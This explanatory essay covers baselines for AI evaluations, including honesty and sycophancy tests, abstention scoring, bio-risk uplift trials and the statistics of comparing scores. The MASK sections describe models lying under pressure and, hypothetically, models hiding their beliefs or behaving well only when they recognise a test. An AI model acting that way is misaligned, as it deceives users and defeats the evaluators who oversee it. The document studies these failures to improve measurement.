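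A simple rule can sometimes score well on an honesty test by using a single clue. HaluEval tests whether models can recognise invented answers, but its invented answers are much longer than its true ones. TurnTrout reports that a rule labelling every answer over 27 characters as invented would be right 93.3% of the time on the question-answering part, where GPT-3.5 scored 62.6%.

### The model as its own baseline

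Checking whether a model's statements are true doesn't show whether a false statement is a lie or a mistake. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief in order to make someone else believe it. It treats a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt encourages it to lie. This definition of belief doesn't require a model to have beliefs in the human sense.

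Suppose a prompt casts a model as the press officer of a tobacco company and a journalist asks whether smoking causes cancer. MASK would test the model in three steps:

1. **Apply pressure.** Record what the model tells the journalist.
2. **Ask plainly.** In separate conversations, ask the model three times whether smoking causes cancer. For yes-or-no claims like this one, also ask two indirect questions about related details.
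3. **Compare.** A language model acts as the judge and reduces each response to a position on the claim. A program then checks whether the position under pressure matches the belief.

A model lies when its statement doesn't match the belief shown by its plain answers. If those answers are inconsistent, the model has no belief on the matter and cannot lie about it. Comparing the belief with the facts gives a separate accuracy score, so a model that sincerely says something false is inaccurate but not dishonest.

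The benchmark has 1,500 examples, of which 500 are private so that developers cannot train on them. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure, which include inventing statistics, defending an earlier falsehood and continuing a draft that contains false claims. In one kind, the prompt contains the relevant facts, so evaluators do not need to ask the model what it believes.

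Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on MASK. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but to score lower on honesty (rank correlations of 0.87 and −0.60). Part of the negative correlation could come from the scoring, because smaller models give consistent answers less often, and MASK never counts a response as a lie when it finds no consistent belief.

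MASK's honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so it also gives full credit for evasion. A program that replied "I can't comment on that" to everything would score 100%. The incoherent base model in *RSI Arena* did well on MASK for the same reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's honesty score is 73.4%, but no model openly stated its belief in more than 46% of examples. So in at least 27% of examples, Claude either evaded the question or had no clear belief. When it had a belief and took a position, it lied at least about 37% of the time. Readers need the shares of honest, evasive and false answers, which Ren and colleagues also report.

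Another useful baseline is the same model's score when it is instructed to be honest. Ren and colleagues found that such an instruction raised the honesty score of Llama-2-7B by 12.2 percentage points and that of Llama-2-13B by 8.8. The dishonesty that the instruction removed was easy to avoid, so it is reasonable to expect a developer to remove it.

The label "lie" can be disputed in some cases. A model that writes a misleading press statement may be following its instructions closely, and MASK builds the intent to mislead into its examples instead of checking for it in each response. The statement is still false and could deceive readers, but the remedy may be a rule about which instructions to follow. The automatic judge also makes mistakes. Its final results matched those from hand labels on 86.4% of the 150 examples that Ren and colleagues labelled.

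### Could the stated belief be a lie too?

The comparison assumes that a model answers sincerely when it is not under pressure. A model with a lasting reason to deceive might give the same false answer with or without pressure. In the invented example below, each model has information that a drug failed its trial and uses it correctly in other tasks.

| | Plain question | Under pressure | MASK's result |
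|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model | "It failed" | "It failed" | Honest, accurate |
| Model that lies under pressure | "It failed" | "It worked" | Lie, accurate |
| Model that always lies about the drug | "It worked" | "It worked" | Honest, inaccurate |
| Model that feigns ignorance | "I don't know" | "It worked" | No belief, so no lie |

The last two models are dishonest, but their dishonesty doesn't lower their honesty scores. A model could also behave well under pressure only because it recognised that it was being tested. Ren and colleagues tried to make this less likely by avoiding names such as "ABC Company", which make a prompt look artificial.

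One reply is that the plain questions give a model little reason to lie, unless it anticipates the comparison or wants to deceive people about the subject in general. The repeated and indirect questions also make lying harder, because the model has to keep a false story consistent across separate conversations. But more capable models give more consistent answers, so this safeguard may be weakest for the models best able to deceive.

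The accuracy score puts a firmer limit on hidden lies. If a model knows the truth and hides it, its stated belief is either false or missing, as in the last two rows of the table. Highly capable models answered more than 70% of the plain questions accurately, so hidden lies could account for at most about 30% of the examples, and most of those are probably ordinary ignorance. Researchers could compare a model's accuracy on subjects where it might have a motive to deceive with its accuracy on equally difficult subjects where it has none. An unexplained gap between the two would be a reason to suspect that the model is hiding what it knows.

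Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, after it had responded under pressure, whether it had just told the truth, with the question worded to remove the pressure. Its replies matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or clearly been honest. This supports the labels for ordinary lies told under pressure, but does little to answer the objection, because a model that conceals its belief when asked one plain question could do so again when asked another.

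The objection therefore limits what a good MASK score can show. A low rate of lying is reassuring only if the model's answers are sincere when it isn't under pressure to lie. A high rate is still evidence of dishonesty, because the model has contradicted itself.

### How far should a user's opinion move the answer?

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear. Ren and colleagues cite earlier tests in which models changed their answers to appeal to different audiences. The model's own answer is again the natural baseline, this time to the same question without the user's opinion. In this invented example, two models answer 100 factual questions:

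| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the user gives no opinion | 90 | 60 |
| Correct when the user suggests a wrong answer | 72 | 57 |
| Loss | 18 | 3 |

Model A gives more correct answers in both conditions, so the second row alone would make it look less sycophantic. The control without an opinion shows that the user's suggestion affected it much more. Models also change some answers by chance, so researchers should also repeat the question without the opinion. If 20% of Model A's correct answers become wrong after a suggestion, but 5% become wrong when researchers repeat the question without one, the suggestion accounts for about 15 percentage points of the drop.

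The best amount of movement is not always zero, because a user's opinion can be evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and users like this one are right a share r of the time. If the user disagrees with the model, and their errors are unrelated, the model's odds of being right become:

**new odds = old odds × (1 − r) / r**

A model that is 80% confident has odds of 4 to 1. The table shows how confident it should remain:

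| Such users are right | Model's confidence after the disagreement | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 80% | Keep the answer |
| 70% of the time | 63% | Keep the answer, with less confidence |
| 90% of the time | 31% | Switch to the user's answer |

A test should include users who suggest the right answer as well as users who suggest the wrong one. Wrong suggestions wouldn't lower the score of a model that ignores all users, but it also wouldn't benefit from correct ones.

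A human comparison group helps interpret the size of the effect. If people lost 12 correct answers after hearing the same wrong suggestions, Model A, which lost 18, would be more easily swayed than people, and Model B would be less easily swayed. The people should see the same questions as the models and have the same information about the user, since they would reasonably defer more to a doctor than to a stranger.

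People are even more useful as a baseline when a question has no agreed answer. Suppose users describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. A model might side with the user in 60% of cases either because it flatters them or because they are mostly in the right. If independent readers judge the same cases and side with the user in 40% of them, the model favours users 20 percentage points more often than the readers do. The setting matters here too, because people are often politer to someone's face than when they judge anonymously. A human baseline also shows only what people do, which can itself be sycophantic.

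### When does guessing pay?

To reward a model for admitting ignorance, a test has to treat a wrong answer as worse than no answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs λ points and abstaining earns 0. If a model has a probability p of being right, the expected score of answering is:

**p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ = p(1 + λ) − λ**

Answering pays when this is above 0, which means that:

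**p > λ / (1 + λ)**

With no penalty for wrong answers, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident, and with a penalty of 3 only if it is more than 75% confident.

Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, for an average score of 0.6 − 0.4λ. It would get 90% right in one group of 60 questions and 15% right in the other 40. If it answers only the first group, it gets 54 right and 6 wrong.

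| Policy | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always answer | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Answer only the first group | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

The penalty decides which constant policy is harder to beat. Always answering is better at λ = 0 and λ = 1, but at λ = 3 it does worse than saying nothing. There is an upper baseline too. If the model could tell exactly which of its answers were right, it would give those 60 and abstain on the rest, for a score of 0.60 at any penalty. The scaled score between the better constant policy and this upper baseline is:

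- **At λ = 1:** (0.48 − 0.20) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.70
- **At λ = 3:** (0.36 − 0) / (0.60 − 0) = 0.60

Both baselines use the model's own knowledge, so the scaled score measures only how well the model chooses when to abstain. At λ = 0 the two baselines are equal, and the test cannot measure this ability.

### Tests that penalise "I don't know"

Most tests use λ = 0, which means they count right answers and take off no points for wrong ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares two models with the same knowledge, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The guesser scores higher on such a test because some of its guesses are correct. Developers choose and tune models partly by these scores, so Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests help keep false answers common.

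In one review of ten influential benchmarks, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which admitting ignorance could score lower than a helpful answer with invented facts. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same criticism of four widely used tests, including MMLU, and adds that they cannot distinguish sensible abstention from failure.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), by the same researchers, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns, in points per 100 questions, are calculated from the paper's results.

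| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 | −46.4 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| Always abstain | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

By accuracy, o4-mini is ahead of GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. With any of the penalties shown, GPT-5-mini scores far higher than o4-mini, but always abstaining scores higher than both. When Kalai and colleagues told the models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. The original difference in accuracy therefore came from GPT-5-mini abstaining more often, not from a lack of knowledge.

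Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question of the main benchmarks instead of adding separate tests for false answers. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With stated error penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below 0, so they answered many questions when they should have abstained.

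Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the proposal. Users rarely say how bad a mistake would be, so a test that includes this information is less like ordinary use. A model could follow a stated rule well and still guess too freely when a patient asks about a dose without giving one. Testing with and without the rule would show whether a model can adjust its caution and how cautious it is by default.

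### A leaderboard with a penalty

The evaluation company Artificial Analysis runs a leaderboard with λ = 1. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced its benchmark, which has 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports that the model is told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, but not by how much.

Artificial Analysis's benchmark scores models from −100 to 100. A model scores 0 if it gives as many right answers as wrong ones, or if it declines every question. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above 0, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The other 36 did no better than a program that always declines to answer. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 13.

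Models can reach similar scores in different ways. A model that gets 40% of questions right, gets 35% wrong and declines 25% scores 5, and so does one that gets 25% right, gets 20% wrong and declines 55%. At launch, Artificial Analysis attributed the high rankings of OpenAI's and xAI's models mainly to accuracy and those of Anthropic's models to fewer false answers.

The leaderboard therefore also gives accuracy and a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. In Artificial Analysis's results from April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, while a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, 17%. By June, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. A program that always abstains would have a rate of 0%, so a low rate is impressive only if the model also answers many questions correctly.

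## What should a dangerous-capability score be compared with?

On a dangerous-capability test, a low score is reassuring, so anything that makes a model do badly also makes it look safe. A vague prompt or too little computing power to reason at length can keep a model from showing all it can do, which researchers call under-elicitation. A human baseline that is too high also makes a model look safer. For example, a model that answers 30% of the questions on a virology test correctly looks weak beside experts who score 50%. But if those experts were exceptional and ordinary ones score 20%, the model outscores most virologists.

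Under-elicitation can change the conclusion of a test. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well models plan AI research experiments. Developers' safety frameworks track the ability to automate AI research, partly because AI systems that improve AI could advance very quickly. A score of 1 means that a model uses experimental computing time as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.0 scored below or above 1 depending on its reasoning setting:

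| Reasoning effort | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.58 | 0.39–0.93 |
| Medium | 0.97 | 0.58–1.81 |
| Maximum | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 |

Someone who tested only the low setting would have concluded that the model was clearly behind the experts.

Refusals also lower scores. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) counted each refusal as 0 in one virology task, where two of four models refused most or all of the prompts. The resulting average is a poor guide to what the models could do for someone who got past their safeguards. Jaffe and Sherburn instead treated refusals as missing data. Two Claude models refused one of the eight tasks in that study, and dropping the task from the whole comparison hardly changed those models' scores.

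Readers need to know how hard the evaluators tried to get a high score. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with a reporting standard and listed the reporting of this effort among the areas where the whole industry was weak.

### From guessing to expert knowledge

Hydrologists use a lower and an upper baseline to show how hard a river is to model. A dangerous-capability test can use a longer series, in which each baseline supports a different claim:

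| Baseline | A model that scores higher | A model that scores lower |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | has some relevant knowledge | may be refusing or using the wrong answer format |
| People without AI or a search engine | knows more than they remember | may still know things they don't |
| Novices with a search engine | has answers they couldn't find in the time allowed | probably adds little to a web search on these questions |
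| Experts | can answer questions that usually require training | is no substitute for an expert on this test |
| Ceiling set by wrong answer keys | is probably repeating mistakes in the key | may still have room to improve |

The claims in the last column hold only if the evaluators got the model to do its best.

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question comes with a list of statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false ones. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, these lists had 4 to 10 statements, so guessing at each statement would give a fully correct answer 6.3% of the time (1 in 16) for the shortest lists and 0.1% (1 in 1,024) for the longest. Novices with a search engine scored 5.1%, which may be little better than guessing, and experts scored 22.2%.

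The experts' score is low partly because they must judge all five statements in a question correctly to get credit for it. Someone who judges 74% of statements correctly will get only 0.74⁵, or 22%, of questions right if the errors are independent. At 90% per statement, the score would be 59%. A model that scores 22% may therefore be getting about three-quarters of the individual statements right.

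The ceiling is easier to estimate when several people have labelled the same items. *TasteBench* (2026), a test of predicting how people rate foods, estimates its ceiling at 82.5%, based on how well two halves of a tasting panel agree in their rankings. The median panellist scored 65.0% and the best model 66.1%. Of the 34 points between the best model and a perfect score, only about 16 seem achievable.

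A model can beat all the human baselines and still be of little help to a novice who doesn't know what to ask. Finding out whether people do better with the model requires a trial.

### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial gives an AI system to some people and withholds it from others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in a physical laboratory in 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience.

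1. **Randomise.** An independent statistician used a computer program to assign 77 people to a group with AI and 76 to a group without it, so the groups would differ only by chance. Everyone had already taken a four-hour course on using AI.
2. **Limit the control group.** The group without AI could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube. The researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results, and did not let this group ask anyone for help online.
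3. **Fix the outcome.** Before the trial, the researchers chose the completion of three core laboratory tasks as the main outcome. Together the tasks stand in for the work of producing a virus.
4. **Grade blind.** The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

Four people with AI and five without it completed all three tasks. If p₁ is the share who succeeded with AI and p₀ the share who succeeded without it, two simple measures of uplift are:

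**ratio = p₁ / p₀ = 0.052 / 0.066 = 0.79**

**difference = p₁ − p₀ = 0.052 − 0.066 = −0.014, or −1.4 percentage points**

Approximate 95% intervals follow from the sizes of the two groups, n₁ and n₀:

**difference ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀]**

**ratio multiplied or divided by exp(1.96 × √[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₀)/(n₀p₀)])**

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The difference lies between −8.8 and +6.1 points, and the ratio between 0.22 and 2.83. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and got 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio. The trial found no uplift on its main outcome, but it cannot rule out that AI doubled the chance of success.

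The ratio and the difference can point in opposite directions, as in this invented example with 1,000 people in each group:

| | Hard task | Easier task |
|---|---|---|
| Succeed without AI | 2 | 400 |
| Succeed with AI | 10 | 600 |
| Ratio (95% interval) | 5 (1.1–22.8) | 1.5 (1.4–1.6) |
| Difference in points (95% interval) | 0.8 (0.1–1.5) | 20 (15.7–24.3) |

AI adds only 8 successes per 1,000 attempts on the hard task, compared with 200 on the easier one, even though the ratio shows a much larger effect on the hard task. If equally many people attempt both, the hard task is the greater danger only if each success does more than 25 times as much harm as a success on the easier one. This could be true if the hard task is making a weapon and the easier one is picking a lock.

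A ratio is hard to interpret without the control group's success rate. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. This could mean a rise from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%.

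Some studies report an odds ratio, which is easy to mistake for the ratio of success rates. The odds are p / (1 − p), so a rise from 40% to 60% has a ratio of 1.5 but an odds ratio of 2.25. Zhang and colleagues write that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but label the interval (2.63 to 6.87) as one for an odds ratio. They also report that adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4. Readers can't tell from the word "uplift" which measure a study used, which is partly why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term.

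### What the biology trials found

The largest recent trials reached different results:

| Trial | Novices | Outcome | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Completing three laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 | Score on the Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Gupta and colleagues, biology | 139 | Expert ratings of written plans | No material uplift | No material uplift |

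The trial by Hong and colleagues did find signs of a smaller benefit. On growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. Pooling the tasks in a model gave a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

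The participants may also have used the AI less effectively than they could have. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, which counts against this explanation. The models date from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about newer ones.

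Zhang and colleagues tested novices on written and computer-based work, with and without AI. Ten novices without science degrees answered biology questions, alternating between the two conditions, and 47 with technical backgrounds did longer tasks under only one. Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the eighth, both groups received the published paper that held the key information, and the group without AI scored 0.58 while the group with AI scored 0.53. AI may have added little on that benchmark because the group without it already had the most useful source.

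The study also tested the models alone, which provides a useful baseline for how well the users used them. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25%, while the best model alone scored 49%, so the novices would have done better by copying its answers. An attacker who learned to rely on the model could therefore gain more than these novices did.

The third trial, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 non-experts to write plans for fictional attacks, with or without an unreleased model. The control group had a search engine. Experts rated the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

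The researchers decided in advance that uplift would count as material only if a rating rose by at least 10% of its scale and by more than chance could explain. This had to hold both for people who wrote a plan with AI from the start and for people who used AI to revise an existing plan. Only the radiological plans met this threshold. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filter, and the new version no longer met it.

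In biology, experts judged 19% of the model's instruction to be at expert level, yet plans made with the model showed no material uplift over those made with a search engine. Expert-level answers do not guarantee a better overall plan. The rule for what counts as material uplift is also strict. If AI raised a plan's estimated chance of success from 1% to 9%, the chance would be nine times as high, but the eight-point rise would not count. Strict rules prevent false alarms, but they also make it easier for a model to look safe when finding no uplift is treated as reassuring.

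Earlier trials were smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, compared a group that had an AI reasoning model with one that had only the internet. Hong and colleagues note that such laboratory pilots had at most ten participants. Anthropic's trials of Claude 4 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safety rules.

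These results are compatible because answering a question, writing a plan and doing laboratory work are different skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing uplift estimates directly across such studies, and recommends separate results for users with different levels of expertise. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3% and an expert team's from 40% to 50%. The novice's relative gain is larger, but the team gains five times as many percentage points. A trial with only novices would not measure the team's gain.

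### Which expert should a model beat?

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives chemistry and biology results relative to PhD-level experts. Experts differ widely, however, so the conclusion depends on whether the baseline is the best, the median or the average one. In this invented example, five experts and a model take the same test:

| Baseline | Score | Model's score | Conclusion |
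|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 55 | 20 | 22 | Better than the experts |
| Average | 25 | 22 | Slightly worse |
| Best | 55 | 22 | Far worse |

The median expert is the right comparison if the worry is that an attacker could use a model instead of recruiting a specialist, since an ordinary specialist might be enough for the attack. The best expert matters more if the worry is that a model could do something nobody has done before. A developer who used the best expert as the baseline for the worry about replacing a specialist would make the model look safer than it is.

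Real results show the same split. METR (2026), which tests what AI models can do, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The model was therefore well ahead of the median virologist, but about 6% of the virologists did at least as well.

Jaffe and Sherburn used the best expert. They recruited 24 people who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the relevant field. Both the experts and the models proposed experiments, and the same AI coding agent carried them out. Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. The researchers measured efficiency like this:

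**compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed to reach the same score**

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30, with an interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier doesn't mean its results were 2.3 times as good. Its final results averaged 1.14 on a scale where a deliberately simple solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1.

The baseline is also easier to beat than "the best of 24 experts" suggests, because each task had only about three experts. A best-expert baseline gets harder to beat as the group grows, since the chance that a group of n experts includes someone from the top tenth of the field is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 27% for three people and 92% for 24. However, comparing the best human attempt with a model's average over several runs puts the models at a disadvantage. A model that beats the baseline has probably overtaken the typical expert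 too, but it may also have overtaken the typical expert without beating the baseline.

Although computing time was equal, an average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, so the model might have done better with a larger budget. But the tasks favoured the models by providing a fast, reliable way to score each attempt, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn removed this scoring from four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The human experts did not try these harder versions, and their results might have fallen too.

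### Human working time as a scale

METR's time horizons use people to measure the difficulty of tasks instead of setting a score to beat. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains the calculation in three steps:

1. **Time the experts.** Record how long people take to complete tasks that range from a few seconds to several hours or more.
2. **Test the model.** Estimate how its chance of success changes with the time a person needs.
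3. **Read off the horizon.** Find the task length at which the model succeeds, for example, 50% of the time.

An invented model might have these results:

| Time a person needs | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's chance of success | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% |

The model's time horizon is four hours at 50% reliability but one hour at 80%. These figures don't measure how long the model itself takes, which could be a few minutes.

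Slow human experts make a model look more capable on this scale. Suppose three people take 2, 4 and 12 hours on a task that the model completes half the time. The task counts as 2 hours long if we use the fastest time, 4 if we use the median and 6 if we use the average. If the experts differed in the same way on every task, using the average instead of the fastest time would triple the model's horizon.

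Testing better models also requires longer tasks. In a progress report from February, METR (2026) noted that the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. Timing one person on each of 50 forty-hour tasks would cost $238,000 at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used for their experts.

### Flaws in human baselines

A human baseline can be misleading even if the people are well qualified. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI outscored experts on the Virology Capabilities Test by 27.7% to 22.2%. But the novices had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had 15 to 30, so the experts might have closed the gap with more time. The result still shows that novices with AI can match experts working quickly if the novices have plenty of time, as an attacker may well have.

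Small groups are another problem. Only ten novices answered the written questions, so a few unusually able or careless people could shift the average. Asking them more questions would make each person's score more reliable but would not make the group more representative.

Zhang and colleagues paid most of these novices by the hour with no bonus for good answers, so the control group had little reason to cheat by using AI but also less reason to try hard. Low effort in the control group exaggerates uplift. Hong and colleagues paid by the hour with a bonus for completing the study. Four of their 76 control participants admitted to occasionally using AI tools, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

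Many reports omit the details that readers need to spot such problems. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks for models that process images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, but only one stated a time limit for the participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, which resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the model's.

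### What if a good baseline costs too much?

Developers can object that they lack the time or money to run such baselines before each release. METR estimates that the trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Four people worked on it for over a year, and four leading AI models came out while the trial was running. Written tests are not always cheaper. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, $2.9 million.

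Starting with a written test can save money, because a trial is less urgent if a model scores far below ordinary experts despite serious attempts to raise its score. METR notes that developers could once rely on such results, but that models now beat experts on most of the biology benchmarks.

Evaluators can also reuse an expert baseline if the questions are the same. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the 107 questions on the Virology Capabilities Test that don't require images, so it compares the model with the experts' score on those questions, 21.1%, instead of their score on the full test.

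METR suggests that companies pool their money and run trials on several models together, perhaps twice a year. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding a model is cheap. Between trials, developers would rely on written tests. This arrangement works only if a developer can strengthen a model's safeguards after release, which isn't possible once people have downloaded the model. Recording participants' progress through intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues did, yields more information from the same participants.

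If a human comparison isn't feasible, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to explain why and to give another reference point, such as the scores of earlier models or the judgement of experts. Earlier models are cheap to test, although they may be dangerous themselves. Expert judgement can be badly wrong. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues:

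| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Suppose a later trial tested only people with AI, and 20% of them succeeded. The AI would seem to be no help if that result were compared with the virologists' guess of 30%, but it would seem to have tripled the success rate if the result were compared with the measured 6.6%.

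## When is a difference from the baseline real?

A model can score better than its baseline without being better. The test may have so few items that the gap is due to chance, the two scores may come from different judges or settings, or the evaluators may have tried harder with one system than with the other.

### A few days of flow

River records often cover thousands of days, but the scores calculated from them are less certain than the number of days suggests. Clark, Vogel and colleagues (2021), in *The abuse of popular performance metrics in hydrologic modeling*, showed that a few large squared errors can dominate the NSE and the KGE. Knoben, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How many models do we need to simulate hydrologic processes*, give examples from earlier studies. In one catchment, 10 of about 4,000 time steps accounted for some 70% of a model's total error. In many of 671 American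 catchments, fewer than 20 days in 15 years accounted for half of the total error.

Clark and colleagues measured the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which scores a model on artificial records built from randomly drawn years. Drawing single days instead would treat the days of one flood as separate pieces of evidence. Clark and Shook explain in *Using gumboot*, their guide to the software, that one-year blocks also preserve the seasonal cycle, and that the method works only if the blocks are roughly independent. The same method was later applied to the National Water Model.

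Suppose a model has a squared error of 10 in each of nine ordinary years and 210 in a year with a great flood. The mean flow's squared error is 100 in each ordinary year and 300 in the flood year. The model's NSE is 1 − 300/1,200, or 0.75. If the mean flow stays fixed, artificial ten-year records give these scores:

| Times the flood year is drawn | Share of artificial records | NSE |
|---|---|---|
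| 0 | 35% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.64 |
| 3 or more | 7% | 0.56 or lower |

The 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.56 to 0.90, so a competing model with a Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) of 0.70 might easily have outscored this one in another decade. Clark and colleagues found that this range was wider than 0.10 in most of the 671 catchments.

Knoben and colleagues calculated this range for the best of 36 models in each of 555 catchments. Even the weakest model scored within the best model's range in at least 50 catchments, and in seven catchments all 36 did. This comparison probably understates how well the data can separate the models, because a difficult flood year tends to lower all their scores. Resampling the difference between two models' scores on the same years would remove much of this shared effect.

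### Four failures against nine

In a refusal test, each failure counts once, so no single item can dominate the score as a flood can. But failures are often rare, and then a handful of them decides the comparison. Suppose a baseline model answers 9 of 200 harmful requests and a new model answers 4. The failure rates are 4.5% and 2%, a gap of 2.5 percentage points. The interval formula from the uplift trials gives:

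**2.5 ± 1.96 × √(0.99² + 1.47²) = 2.5 ± 3.5, or −1.0 to 6.0 points**

The numbers under the square root are the standard errors of the two rates, in percentage points. The new model could be anywhere from six points better than the baseline to one point worse.

For a single rate near 0% or 100%, Weidener and colleagues use the Wilson interval, because the ordinary one is often too narrow there. For k failures in n items, with z = 1.96, it is:

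**[2k + z² ± z√(z² + 4k(1 − k/n))] / [2(n + z²)]**

This gives intervals of 0.8% to 5.0% for the new model and 2.4% to 8.3% for the baseline. The method also works when a model never fails. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, gives an interval of 96% to 100% for a model that refused all 100 prompts, so a perfect score on 100 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of about 4%.

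If both models saw the same 200 prompts, a paired comparison is sharper. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference on each item and then the standard error of those differences. Some prompts are hard for almost any model, and pairing removes the luck of how many of them the test happens to include. For yes-or-no results, let b be the number of prompts that only the baseline fails and c the number that only the new model fails:

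**standard error of the difference = √[(b + c) − (b − c)²/n] / n**

The gain depends on how many failures the models share:

| Prompts both fail | Only the baseline fails | Only the new model fails | 95% interval, in points | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 4 | −1.0 to 6.0 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | −0.4 to 5.4 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.3 to 4.7 | 0.06 |

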